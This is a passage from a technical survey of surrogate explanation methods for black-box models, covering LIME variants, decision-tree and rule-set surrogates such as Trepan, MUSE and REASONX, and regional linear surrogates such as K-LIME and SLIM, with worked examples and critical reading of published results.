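where m_in is the weighted average of feature j over the copies in the same quartile as x, and m_out is its average over the other copies. (They write the bracket in terms of the normal distribution, but the two forms are equal.) Each coefficient is therefore proportional to the model's slope along that feature, and a feature the model ignores gets zero. Garreau and von Luxburg take this as evidence that LIME finds meaningful features.

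The factor in brackets can be zero or negative. For example, a standardised feature with the value 0.6 lies in the quartile from 0 to 0.674. With a very wide kernel, the copies in this quartile average 0.325 and the others average −0.108, so β_j = 0.43·a_j. Narrowing the kernel moves the weighted samples towards 0.6. At σ = 0.88, their centre reaches the middle of the quartile and the two averages coincide, so the coefficient is zero however large a_j is. At σ = 0.5, the coefficient is −0.25·a_j, because most of the weight outside the quartile now lies above it. If a_j is positive, a user would wrongly conclude that the feature lowers the output.

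This particular effect should not occur with the library's own distance when the model is linear and the features are independent, although Garreau and von Luxburg expect that distance to behave the same way. The library gives one factor to every value within the quartile and another to every value outside it, so the kernel width changes neither average. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to the default implementation and derives explicit formulas for its coefficients, which depend on the settings and on averages of the black-box model's output.

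They also prove that the surrogate's error at x doesn't generally tend to zero, even for a linear model, because the surrogate can't distinguish two values in the same quartile. For example, if the model has a single feature and outputs its value, the surrogate with a wide kernel predicts 0.325 at 0.6, and more samples won't improve this.

### Sampling close to the input

If the weights discard most of the samples, one remedy is to draw samples only from the region the explanation should cover. SLDS-LMU's textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* describes this as merging LIME's sampling and weighting steps into one. Local Surrogate draws its samples around the nearest class boundary, so it works only for classifiers. When an input lies deep inside a class, the boundary that Local Surrogate describes may be far from it.

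S-LIME, proposed by Gaudel and colleagues, samples around x itself. For tabular data, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each feature and weights all samples equally. For images, it fades each patch partly towards black instead of removing it. As σ tends to zero, the surrogate's coefficients approach the gradient of the black-box model, provided the gradient exists.

One test used a logistic regression trained on Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, and measured recall, the share of the model's features that the explanations found. With each method at its best width, recall was 0.52 for LIME and 1.00 for S-LIME. For a small neural network on the same data, R² was 0.31 with LIME and 0.79 with S-LIME. The recall figures are the better evidence, because R² depends on the neighbourhood, and a neighbourhood where the model is almost linear is easy to fit.

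S-LIME has little advantage for models whose output changes in steps. Its R² for a decision tree was 0.46 on diabetes data, the same as LIME's, and 0.34 on Compas, where LIME's was 0.36. The gradient of a tree is zero almost everywhere, so a narrow enough S-LIME assigns zero influence to every feature, which is correct but useless to a reader. The method also doesn't work for text, since a word can't be partly present.

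### Replacing the straight line

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu's *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (December 2025) changes both the sampling and the surrogate. Its method, HF-LIME, picks a random direction from x and then a random distance up to a maximum radius, with probabilities that follow LIME's kernel. This sampling comes from an earlier method, LEMON, which fits a linear surrogate to the samples. HF-LIME instead fits a spline model, a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x_j − t), each flat on one side of a threshold t and rising in a straight line on the other.

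Shrestha and colleagues tested the three methods on five tabular datasets, with three types of black-box model and six kernel widths, and measured the root mean squared error on 50,000 new samples around each input. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. Most of the improvement over LIME therefore came from the sampling. The results include exceptions to the paper's claim that HF-LIME was the most accurate in every setting. For a neural network on the breast cancer data at LIME's default width, LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

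LIME's error in that same setting was 0.985, even though a constant guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5 when predicting a probability. The error is probably this large because the test covers a region that LIME doesn't sample. The wine data has 13 features, which gives a default kernel width of 2.7. A kernel this wide has little effect when it weights rows drawn from the data distribution. But when it is used as a sampling distribution for standardised features, it produces rows that typically lie almost ten standard deviations from x, well beyond the data, where LIME's straight line has to extrapolate.

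Results for narrow kernels are more informative about local accuracy. With a kernel width of 0.1 and a random forest trained on credit data, the errors were 0.092 for LIME, 0.045 for LEMON and 0.018 for HF-LIME. Splines can curve to follow the steps in the forest's predictions, which may explain why HF-LIME improves on LEMON here while S-LIME gained so little on trees.

A surrogate can be more accurate without giving a better explanation. HF-LIME treats each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combines the coefficients for each feature. A hinge that is flat at x has no influence on nearby predictions, but its coefficient still counts. Adding coefficients can also cancel a real effect. For example, f(x) = x can be written as t + max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x), where the hinge coefficients, 1 and −1, sum to zero. The experiments evaluated the surrogate's predictions but not these feature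 scores.

### Choosing the width for each input

All these methods still need a width or a radius, and no single value suits every input. When Gaudel and colleagues explained a deep neural network's classification of three time series, S-LIME's best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a logistic regression, one width was best for all the inputs. They suggest choosing the width with the highest R², which in their tests usually also found the relevant features. OptiLIME, an earlier method, chooses the width that best balances R² with agreement across repeated runs. Such searches run LIME many times, which Stadler and colleagues consider computationally demanding. Their method uses the statistical theory of experimental design to pick a small set of informative samples. This reduces the number of queries to the black-box model, but users still have to choose a width.

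Anwar and colleagues avoid setting a width for each explanation. Their method, MASALA, plots the black-box model's predictions against each feature and divides the feature's range into sections where the trend is roughly linear. To explain x, it fits a linear regression to the training rows that share a section with x on every feature. This step uses no random sampling, so repeated explanations of the same input are identical.

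Matching on every feature becomes much harder as features are added. Ten features with four sections each give about a million combinations, while the larger of Anwar and colleagues' two datasets has about 46,000 rows. There would be fewer combinations to fill if the features were strongly correlated. Anwar and colleagues also measure fidelity only at x itself, which Plumb and colleagues warn against, and on only 20 inputs per dataset. A method called MAPLE instead uses a random forest to select comparable training rows.

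## A decision tree or rule set fitted everywhere and read along one path

A local surrogate needs a neighbourhood, and someone has to choose its size. A decision tree fitted to the whole input space avoids that choice because its learned splits divide the space into regions. Every input in a region gets the same label and explanation.

An analyst trains the tree on the black-box model's labels. To explain a prediction, the analyst follows the input from the root to a leaf and lists the conditions along the way. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) includes a small tree for mortgage default. It predicts no default for a borrower with a credit score above 748. For a lower score, it predicts default if the borrower is behind on payments and no default otherwise.

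The cutoffs can also show how to change a prediction. A borrower who is behind on payments and has a score of 700 would move to "no default" with a score above 748. Crossing a cutoff doesn't always reverse the prediction, though Islam and colleagues suggest that it does. If the borrower with a score of 700 has no late payments, the tree already predicts "no default", and a higher score only leads to another leaf with the same label.

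### Simplifying the path

Suppose a bank's surrogate tree splits on income at 30 (in thousands), then on age at 60, then on income at 50, and approves only applicants who pass all three tests. For a 40-year-old earning 70, the path is "income above 30, age below 60, income above 50". The last condition implies the first, so the path reduces to the equivalent "income above 50, age below 60". A path of any length needs at most one lower and one upper limit for each numerical feature.

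Dropping another condition for brevity does change the meaning. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants earn above 50, 700 are under 60, and 300 meet both conditions.

| Explanation of an approval | Applicants who satisfy it | Share of them the tree approves |
|---|---|---|
| Income above 50 and age below 60 | 300 | 100% |
| Income above 50 | 400 | 75% |
| Age below 60 | 700 | 43% |

The shorter rules have higher coverage, but they are wrong for some of the people they cover. A 65-year-old earning 70 would read "income above 50" and wrongly expect a loan.

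An explanation can safely omit a condition that the prediction doesn't depend on. Suppose the tree also approved applicants aged 60 or over who earn above 40. Applicants earning above 50 would then get a loan at any age, but age would still be on the path because the tree splits on it before reaching the last income test. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes sufficient reasons, a notion from formal logic that removes such conditions. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of the input's feature values that fixes the tree's prediction, whatever values the other features take. For the applicant earning 70, income alone would be a sufficient reason.

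### Trepan: new samples for every split

These simplifications preserve what the tree does, but the tree may not match the black-box model. The tree's lower splits are especially unreliable because few training examples reach them. If a dataset has 303 patients and every split halves the group, each branch has about 19 patients after four splits.

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, address this with an algorithm called Trepan. Before choosing a split, Trepan generates new examples that satisfy the conditions on the path so far and labels them with the neural network. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples for each split. Trepan draws each feature from its own distribution in the training data, so the new examples can combine values that rarely occur together, such as an age of 20 and 30 years of work experience.

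Trepan also chooses which part of the tree to extend next. It gives each node n the priority

reach(n) · (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. If 40% of inputs reach a node and fidelity there is 90%, the priority is 0.04. If 5% reach another node and fidelity there is 50%, the priority is 0.025. Trepan extends the first node, although the tree's label at the second is no better than a coin toss. This is a sensible way to raise global fidelity, but people with unusual inputs may get the worst explanations. Trepan stops at a fixed tree size, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments, so it may never reach the second node.

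Trepan's splits can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which makes trees smaller but their paths harder to read. When an input passes such a test, an analyst can simplify the split by listing just two conditions that the input meets.

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four datasets. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the true labels.

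| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 / Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

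Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They had fewer nodes, but each node could contain several conditions. Measured by total number of conditions, they were larger than C4.5's on every task except protein-coding DNA.

An analyst using the tree to find out why the network made a particular mistake would often find that the tree had not made it, even though the fidelity figures look high. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of sequences. There are two classes, so exactly one model was right in each disagreement. Since the tree's accuracy was 3 points lower than the network's, the tree must have been right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of all sequences. The network was wrong on 9.4% in total, so the tree reproduced about 40% of its errors. The same calculation gives 58%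 for protein-coding DNA.

### MUSE: regions that the user can choose

A tree's layout depends on which splits help the fit, so the features a user cares about may be scattered across its branches. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) offers an alternative called MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), which produces a rule set with two levels. An outer condition defines a region, such as patients who smoke and do not exercise, and inner rules describe how the black-box model labels patients there. If the user names features of interest, MUSE defines the regions using only those features.

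Apart from constants, MUSE looks for the rule set R that minimises

λ₁ · conditions(R) + λ₂ · shared(R) + λ₃ · overlap(R) − λ₄ · cover(R) + λ₅ · disagreement(R)

Here "shared" counts features that appear in both the outer and the inner conditions. "Overlap" counts cases where an input satisfies more than one rule, and "cover" counts inputs that satisfy at least one. "Disagreement" counts cases where an input satisfies a rule whose label differs from the black-box model's. The weights λ₁ to λ₅ set the balance between the terms. In the experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues also allowed at most 20 rules and five regions.

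Finding the best rule set is computationally intractable, so MUSE uses a search that is guaranteed to reach about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weak because Lakkaraju and colleagues add very large constants to the score to keep it positive. An empty rule set has no conditions, overlap or disagreement, so it scores close to the maximum unless λ₄ is enormous. The case for MUSE therefore rests on its experimental results.

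In the main experiment, a five-layer neural network diagnosed depression from the records of about 33,000 people. MUSE's fidelity was about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 conditions to match it. One of these, Interpretable Decision Sets, matched MUSE's fidelity for a given number of rules. Ten conditions are a lot to read, and 80% is not high if one label is much more common than the other. If the network labeled 75% of people healthy, a single rule labeling everyone healthy would agree with it 75% of the time.

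Unlike the paths of a tree, MUSE's rules can overlap or leave some inputs uncovered. They covered 95% to 98% of inputs, with an overlap of 1% to 2%. An input that no rule covers gets the most common label among uncovered inputs, but no explanation.

Lakkaraju and colleagues then tested whether people could use the rules. They showed each of 33 participants an explanation from one of three methods and asked five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy. Accuracy was 94.5% with MUSE, with an average time of 160 seconds, compared with 89.2% and 231 seconds for Interpretable Decision Sets, and 83.7% and 369 seconds for Bayesian Decision Lists, an ordered list of rules. The difference in speed is more convincing than MUSE's lead in accuracy over Interpretable Decision Sets, which amounts to about three answers out of 55 if the groups were equal in size.

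Another 11 participants saw rules whose regions used the features in the question. They answered 98.3% correctly and took 78 seconds. This test favours customisation, because a real user may not know in advance which features matter.

The researchers marked the answers against the explanation, so a participant could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the neural network wherever the rules did not match it. In a final survey, all 12 participants preferred MUSE to LIME for such questions. LIME was at a disadvantage because it doesn't specify where each local explanation applies.

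### How depth and region affect accuracy

Trepan and MUSE limit the size of the surrogate and accept some loss of fidelity across the whole input space. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) add coverage as a third quantity to trade off against size and fidelity. In their two-dimensional example, a global tree of depth five with seven leaves had an accuracy of 0.92 against the black-box model on a grid of points. They argue that a tree of the same size could do at least as well on a smaller region, or that a smaller tree could be as accurate there.

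To test how the size of the region affects the surrogate, they drew 2,000 points uniformly from spheres of different sizes around one input. They fitted a logistic regression to a neural network trained on half-moons. The surrogate's accuracy rose as the sphere shrank and then levelled off. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest sphere and negative in the smaller ones. They also fitted trees to a network trained on concentric circles. Without a depth limit, the trees were accurate at every radius and became simpler as the sphere shrank.

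However, the pattern depends on where the region lies. Suppose the black-box model labels a point positive if it is inside a circle of radius 1, and inputs are spread evenly over a square from −2 to 2 in each direction. The best tree with one split labels everything negative and is 80% accurate. Four splits can form a box around the circle and raise accuracy to 96%. In a ball of radius 0.3 around the circle's rightmost point, the boundary is almost vertical, and one split is enough for about 98%. But around the point on the circle halfway between the rightmost and the topmost, the boundary is diagonal, and the best single split is only about 75% accurate, worse than the 80% for one split over the whole square. Shrinking the ball further doesn't help. A tree with linear models in its leaves could follow the diagonal more easily.

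### REASONX: putting queries to the tree

A path explains why the tree gave a label, but a user may have other questions, such as what would change the label. State and colleagues built REASONX to answer them. The tree can be the model being explained, or a global or local surrogate for it. REASONX turns each path into a set of linear constraints and combines these with constraints the user supplies.

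Suppose the original loan tree, which approves only applicants under 60 who earn above 50, refuses a 40-year-old earning 45, and the user asks what would lead to approval at the same age. REASONX adds "age = 40" to the conditions on the path to approval, giving "income above 30, age below 60, income above 50, age = 40". It then removes the redundant conditions, which leaves "income above 50, age = 40". It can also look for the smallest change, using 50 plus a tiny margin as the minimum income because there is no lowest income above 50. For a 65-year-old whose age cannot fall, the constraints contradict each other and REASONX returns no answer.

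Users can also restrict an answer to chosen features, which is called projection. Projecting the path to approval onto income gives "income above 50", but this means only that approval is possible at some age. Without the age condition, the answer has the same flaw as the shortened rule in the table of loan explanations. If the user has already fixed the age at 40, projection loses no information.

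When the tree is a surrogate, an answer can be right about the tree but wrong about the black-box model. REASONX checks answers about changing the label by drawing 10,000 points uniformly from the region described and reporting how many the black-box model labels as the tree predicts. This check works only if the region bounds every numerical feature and fixes the others, and its result may differ from fidelity on real data, which is not uniformly distributed.

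State and colleagues compared global and local surrogate trees, all with a maximum depth of three, on five datasets.

| Dataset | Fidelity, global tree | Fidelity, local tree | Conditions per path, global / local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.921 | 0.946 | 2.98 / 1.27 |
| South German Credit | 0.767 | 0.952 | 2.93 / 2.03 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.983 | 0.874 | 2.97 / 2.93 |
| Default Credit Card Clients | 0.921 | 0.994 | 3.00 / 2.56 |
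| Australian Credit Approval | 0.905 | 0.991 | 2.28 / 1.64 |

The local trees were more faithful on four datasets and clearly less faithful on Give Me Some Credit. As in the circle example, a smaller region is not always easier to fit. The comparison also favours the local trees because State and colleagues held all categorical and ordinal features fixed when they sampled each neighbourhood, which left each local tree fewer features to model. As a result, a local tree could not name occupation or education as a reason. On South German Credit, local fidelity was 0.952, but REASONX could describe a way to change the label for only 65% of inputs. State and colleagues attribute such failures to neighbourhoods that contain only one class.

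A deeper global tree had modestly higher fidelity. On Adult Income, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, it rose from 0.921 at depth three to 0.940 at depth four and 0.948 at depth five. The average number of rules for changing the label rose from 4.3 to 14.4.

They also compared REASONX with Anchors, a local method that searches for a short rule around each input. With a required confidence of 0.95, the depth-three tree's rules were right 97.9% of the time and covered 69% of inputs on average, compared with 93.0% and 17% for Anchors. But the tree's rules met the confidence requirement for only 70% of the inputs, while Anchors explained all of them. The averages are therefore taken over different sets of inputs, and those missing from REASONX's average are probably harder.

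For a tree ensemble such as a random forest, an analyst can take rules from the model itself instead of fitting a surrogate. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, collect the paths of all the trees and select a small set that meets the user's constraints. For a local explanation, they consider only the rules relevant to the input being explained. Each selected rule is a path in one of the trees, but that path alone doesn't determine the prediction because the other trees also contribute.

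### Different trees, different reasons

Islam and colleagues note that several different trees can solve the same problem, which is a serious objection to reading one path as the reason for a prediction. Suppose the bank's black-box model approves exactly those applicants who earn above 50 and are under 60. One surrogate tree splits on income first and another on age first. Both have two splits and match the model on every input. For a 65-year-old earning 40, the first tree's explanation is "income at most 50" and the second's is "age at least 60". Both trees have perfect global and local fidelity, so neither measure can help the analyst choose between them. An applicant who saw only the first explanation might raise their income above 50 and still be refused because of their age.

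One reply is to report every sufficient reason instead of one path. In this example, either an income of 40 or an age of 65 is enough for refusal. Both trees yield the same two reasons, because sufficient reasons depend on the labels a tree assigns and not on the order of its splits. However, the list may be long, since an input with many features may have many sufficient reasons.

This reply fails if the trees give different labels to inputs outside the data. Suppose everyone in the bank's data who earns above 50 owns a home and nobody else does. A tree that splits on home ownership would match the model on all the data, even though the model ignores home ownership. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that when features are correlated, an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still use entirely different features from the black-box model. It extends MUSE to produce such explanations deliberately,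 favouring features that users consider relevant and leaving out those they consider problematic. Whether race and gender appeared in an explanation affected how much users trusted the model.

Trepan's sampling offers some protection here. It draws each feature separately, so it would generate renters with high incomes, and the model's labels for them would show that home ownership has no effect. A fidelity score computed only on the bank's data would not reveal this.

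REASONX partly addresses this by combining several trees. State and colleagues trained two trees on separate halves of the Adult Income data and asked what would change one person's predicted income to more than $50,000. One tree required a capital gain above 5,095.5 and the other a gain above 5,119, so the combined constraint is a gain above 5,119. These were standalone models rather than surrogates for one black-box model, but the same query would work for surrogates. Agreement between surrogates would not prove that the black-box model uses capital gain, since both could rely on the same correlated feature.

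In another of their examples, the two trees use different conditions to assign the same label. A tree trained on the data classifies a person as earning more than $50,000 because of a capital gain above 7,055.5 and an age over 20. For the same label, the surrogate tree for a gradient boosting model uses a capital gain above 7,073.5 and an education level of at most 12.5. Less education is an unlikely reason for a high predicted income, and the education condition may be on the path only because the tree had to split there. The analyst can check by raising the education level in that person's record and querying the boosting model again.

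## Dividing the input space and fitting one linear model per region

A tree with one fixed output per leaf has to split repeatedly to approximate a steady slope in the black-box model's output, which a linear model can follow without any splits. Several surrogates therefore divide the input space into a few regions and fit a linear model in each. Together, these models form one global surrogate, and each model's coefficients explain every prediction in its region.

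For the black-box model x² on the interval from −1 to 1, a split at 0 gives the two-piece surrogate with slopes −1 and 1. Its mean squared error of 0.0056 is the lowest that any single split can achieve. If the two regions have half-widths h₁ and h₂, which are also their shares of the inputs, the total error is

(4/45) · (h₁⁵ + h₂⁵), with h₁ + h₂ = 1

which is smallest when the regions are equally wide. Splitting at 0.5 first would leave an error of 0.021. A tree with constant leaves would gain nothing from a split at 0, because x² has the same average on both sides.

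After the split at 0, splitting the right half again at 0.5 replaces its slope of 1 with slopes of 0.5 below the new boundary and 1.5 above it. The error in the right half falls from 0.0056 to 0.00035. The explanation at 0.8 becomes 1.5, close to the true slope of 1.6, but the user now has three slopes to read.

### K-LIME: clusters of similar inputs

*Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI* (Hall, Gill and colleagues, 2017) describes K-LIME, a method in software from the company H2O.ai. K-LIME first groups the training rows with K-means, which places K centres, then repeatedly assigns each row to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its rows until the groups stop changing.

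K-LIME then fits a generalised linear model, such as a linear or logistic regression, to the black-box model's outputs in each cluster. It chooses the number of clusters, K, that gives the models' combined predictions the highest R². It also fits one model to all the rows and uses that for any cluster with fewer than 20 members. Unlike LIME, it does not generate altered copies of the input.

R² on the rows used for fitting tends to rise as clusters are added, so it gives little reason to keep K small. K-means also does not use the black-box model's output. Suppose the output is 0 up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 1. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, two clusters still meet at 0. The line fitted to the right-hand cluster has a slope of 0.5, but the true slope at each input there is either 0 or 1. Yao and colleagues call such averages, which match no actual group, "phantom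 populations".

### LIME-SUP: splits that improve the linear fit

A tree that chooses splits for the best linear fit would split this function at 0.5 and reproduce it exactly. *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses such a tree. LIME-SUP starts with one linear model for all the rows. It tries splits on different features, fits a linear model on each side, and keeps the split with the lowest total error. It repeats this within each region until the tree reaches a maximum depth, the region has too few rows, or the fit is good enough. Finally, it removes splits that barely improve the fit on separate validation data and refits the linear models with Lasso to reduce the number of terms.

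A second version builds the tree from the black-box model's slopes instead of its outputs. For x², the slope is 2x, and a tree with constant leaves fitted to 2x would also split at 0 first. This version needs a model with usable slopes. Hu and colleagues were explaining gradient boosting models, whose outputs change in steps, so they first fitted a neural network to the outputs and used the network's slopes.

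They compared both versions with K-LIME on simulated data and two sets of loan records from Wells Fargo, the bank where they worked. The table gives R² against the black-box model on test data. For K-LIME, it shows the best of three K-means variants.

| Data | Rows | Features in the surrogate | Regions | LIME-SUP, outputs | LIME-SUP, slopes | K-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50,000 | 6 | 8 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
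| Personal loans | about 37,000 | 24 | at most 16 | 0.754 | 0.727 | 0.588 |
| Mortgages | 1,000,000 | 7 | 8 | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.962 |

The simulated model contains the square of one feature, and LIME-SUP's first split fell near 0 on that feature, as in the x² example. A single linear model had an R² of 0.27. The output-based version of LIME-SUP also had lower errors than K-LIME inside K-LIME's own clusters, so its advantage didn't depend on which regions the researchers used for scoring.

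The simulation put K-LIME at a disadvantage because the inputs had no clusters. Hu and colleagues also wrote their own version of K-LIME and gave it as many clusters as the tree had regions, instead of using R² to choose K. This is a reasonable way to compare surrogates of equal size, but it doesn't show how the commercial software would have performed. On the mortgage data, K-LIME was nearly as accurate as the tree, and the stronger argument for the tree is that its regions are easier to describe. A short list of conditions defines each region, while a K-means cluster is the set of inputs closer to one centre than to any other.

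### How many regions a surrogate needs

*Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) develops LIME-SUP into SLIM, which can fit a curve for each feature instead of a straight line. With curves, SLIM can fit x² without splitting, and it has to split only for interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

Searching for splits takes a lot of computation. With 100 features and 50 possible split points for each, choosing one split requires fitting 10,000 candidate models, two for each possible split. To reduce this work, SLIM sorts the rows into bins between the split points and stores the sums that least squares needs for each bin. It can then fit the models on both sides of a split by adding up the stored sums, without another pass through the data.

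On about 17,000 hourly records of bicycle rentals, SLIM reached an R² of 0.986 against the black-box model with three regions. It separated working days from other days, then divided the working days by temperature. This captured the commuter peaks that occur only on working days. On simulated data with several interactions, 32 regions gave an R² of 0.992, and pruning to 12 lowered it to 0.985.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared SLIM with three older tree algorithms, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. SLIM tries every split point on every feature. The other three first choose a feature with a statistical test, then look for a split point on it. All four fitted a linear model in each region, and Herbinger and colleagues repeated each simulation 100 times.

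In one simulation, the data followed the formula x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, so the interaction was smooth and the slope for x₂ rose steadily with x₃. In another, the slope for x₂ jumped between −8, 0, 8 and 16, depending on a yes-or-no feature and on whether x₁ was above its mean. The table shows the average number of regions and R² on test data when the black-box model was a gradient boosting model and the settings allowed the most splits.

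| Algorithm | Regions, smooth | R², smooth | Regions, abrupt | R², abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 | 0.991 | 4.0 | 0.987 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 | 0.991 | 4.0 | 0.987 |
| MOB | 12.9 | 0.991 | 14.6 | 0.977 |
| CTree | 14.1 | 0.990 | 13.5 | 0.956 |

SLIM and GUIDE found the four regions of the abrupt model every time. MOB and CTree mostly split on x₂ itself, so they used more than three times as many regions and still fit worse. No algorithm had this advantage on the smooth interaction. With a stricter stopping rule, SLIM used about two regions there and still had an R² of 0.963, so the dozen extra regions it used under the looser rule added less than 0.03 to R².

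Herbinger and colleagues also tested SLIM on a model with curved effects. With linear models in the regions, SLIM needed 20 regions on average, and 61% of the splits were on features that had no interactions. It needed only about two regions with flexible curves, but a user then has to read each effect from a plot instead of a single coefficient.

They also measured how often two trees fitted to different samples grouped the same inputs together. MOB and CTree were often more stable than SLIM and GUIDE. Refitting an unstable tree can move someone into another region and change the explanation they get. All these results come from simulations with at most ten features, so they are better evidence about which kinds of interaction suit each algorithm than about how many regions a real model needs.

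### Reasons for credit decisions

Lenders have a practical interest in these surrogates. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act among the US laws that may require explanations. Slides from Wells Fargo (2018) list ambiguous attribution in credit scoring among the challenges of machine learning. To get reasons from a regional surrogate, the lender finds the applicant's region and multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's value for that feature.

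Hall and colleagues give an example of K-LIME on public credit card data. The black-box model gives one customer a 0.740 probability of default, and the surrogate for the customer's cluster gives 0.817. The surrogate's intercept is 0.418. A two-month delay on the most recent payment adds 0.251, and four other late payments add between 0.019 and 0.056 each. K-LIME turns these contributions into a ranked list of reasons, with the most recent delay first.

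The intercept is the largest number in this calculation, but it isn't on the list. It is the surrogate's output when every feature is zero, and it differs between clusters. Hall warns that the intercept can sometimes account for the most important local behaviour. A customer may therefore have a high predicted risk partly because of the cluster they are in, and this would not appear among the ranked reasons.

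SLIM has a similar gap. Hu and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts default for a million mortgages, using 19 features in the surrogate, and obtained an R² of 0.967. The first split separated borrowers who were behind on payments from those who were up to date. Payment status is therefore constant within each region, and its importance there is zero. An explanation that listed only the region's coefficients would omit payment status, so the user has to read the path through the tree together with the linear model.

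These examples are weaker evidence than a record of actual credit decisions. Hall and colleagues wrote their example for a vendor's manual. Hu and colleagues used real loan records, but they report how well the surrogates fit, not whether the bank used them to give any borrower reasons.

### Jumps at region boundaries

Explanations are identical within a region but can differ sharply across a boundary. For x² with a split at 0, the explanation is a slope of −1 at −0.01 and a slope of 1 at 0.01, while the true slopes are −0.02 and 0.02. Checking the predictions alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because both lines give −0.167 at 0, so the surrogate's output doesn't jump there. A coherence measure based on overlapping neighbourhoods wouldn't reveal it either, since the regions never overlap.

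A high R² doesn't rule out such jumps. For the smooth interaction in the simulations, a surrogate with one split at x₃ = 0 has an R² of about 0.96, but its slope for x₂ is 2.5 on one side of the split and 5.5 on the other. The true slope at the boundary is 4.

Two nearly identical inputs can also get considerably different predictions if they fall in different regions, which Hu and colleagues name as a limitation of SLIM. In their mortgage example, the tree splits borrowers who are behind on payments at a credit score of about 640 (the paper also gives 610). The effect of the loan-to-value ratio, which compares the size of the loan with the value of the home, changes more at this split than any other effect. Two borrowers with scores of 639 and 641 could therefore receive different explanations of how much that ratio matters.

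Few inputs lie close to any one boundary, but each split adds another boundary. If three splits are independent and each has 5% of inputs within a small margin of it, about 14% of inputs are close to at least one.

In some industries, users want sharp regions despite these jumps. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, point out that insurers already manage risks by segment and find it hard to fit individual predictions into that practice. Their surrogate divides a map into connected segments, chosen to minimise the variation in the black-box model's predictions within them, and gives each segment the average prediction. Neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary can therefore get different predicted risks. Finding the best segments takes too long for large datasets, so the method first merges nearby locations, with a guaranteed limit on the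 resulting loss of accuracy.

### Blending the regional models

Soft assignment removes the jump by mixing the regional models with weights that change gradually from one region to the next. For x² with two regions, the right-hand line could have the weight

w(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10x))

and the left-hand line the weight 1 − w(x). The averaged slope is then −0.05 at −0.01 and 0.05 at 0.01, close to the true values. At 0.8, the right-hand line has almost all the weight, so the slope is still about 1 and the explanation there is no more accurate than before.

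An averaged coefficient is also harder to interpret. At x = 0.2, the average of the two slopes is 0.76, but the blended surrogate has a slope of 1.18. This is because increasing x also shifts weight from one line to the other, which the averaged coefficient leaves out. The true slope is 0.4, so the blended surrogate's slope is less accurate at this input than the right-hand line's slope of 1.

More regions mean more to read. LIME-SUP's mortgage surrogate has eight regions and seven features, so a borrower's explanation consists of three conditions and at most seven coefficients. If all eight models contributed, it would have up to 56 coefficients and eight weights.

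A varying-coefficient model makes each coefficient a smooth function of other features, so it needs no regions. Hu and colleagues were working on this as a remedy for SLIM's jumps. Yao and colleagues note that nobody can estimate separate coefficients from a single observation without further assumptions, such as smoothness or shared groups. This form can be easier to read than a tree when one feature smoothly controls the effect of another, but a coefficient that depends on ten features at once would itself be a black box. In the smooth simulation, the formula 4 + 3x₃ gives the slope for x₂ exactly, while the trees needed about 14 regions to approximate it. For smooth interactions like this one, Herbinger and colleagues recommend considering a global model with explicit terms for pairs of features.

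Blending also requires the analyst to choose how gradually the weights change. If they change very quickly, the jump returns. If they change very slowly, both lines for x² have a weight of about one half everywhere, and the surrogate is flat again.

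## MAPLE: a random forest that chooses the neighbourhood

A single tree has sharp boundaries, so two nearly identical inputs can get different explanations. A random forest contains many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and their boundaries fall in different places. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduces MAPLE, which uses such a forest to give every input its own neighbourhood and then fits a linear model there. LIME also fits a linear model, but it sets the neighbourhood with a kernel width instead of a forest fitted to the whole dataset.

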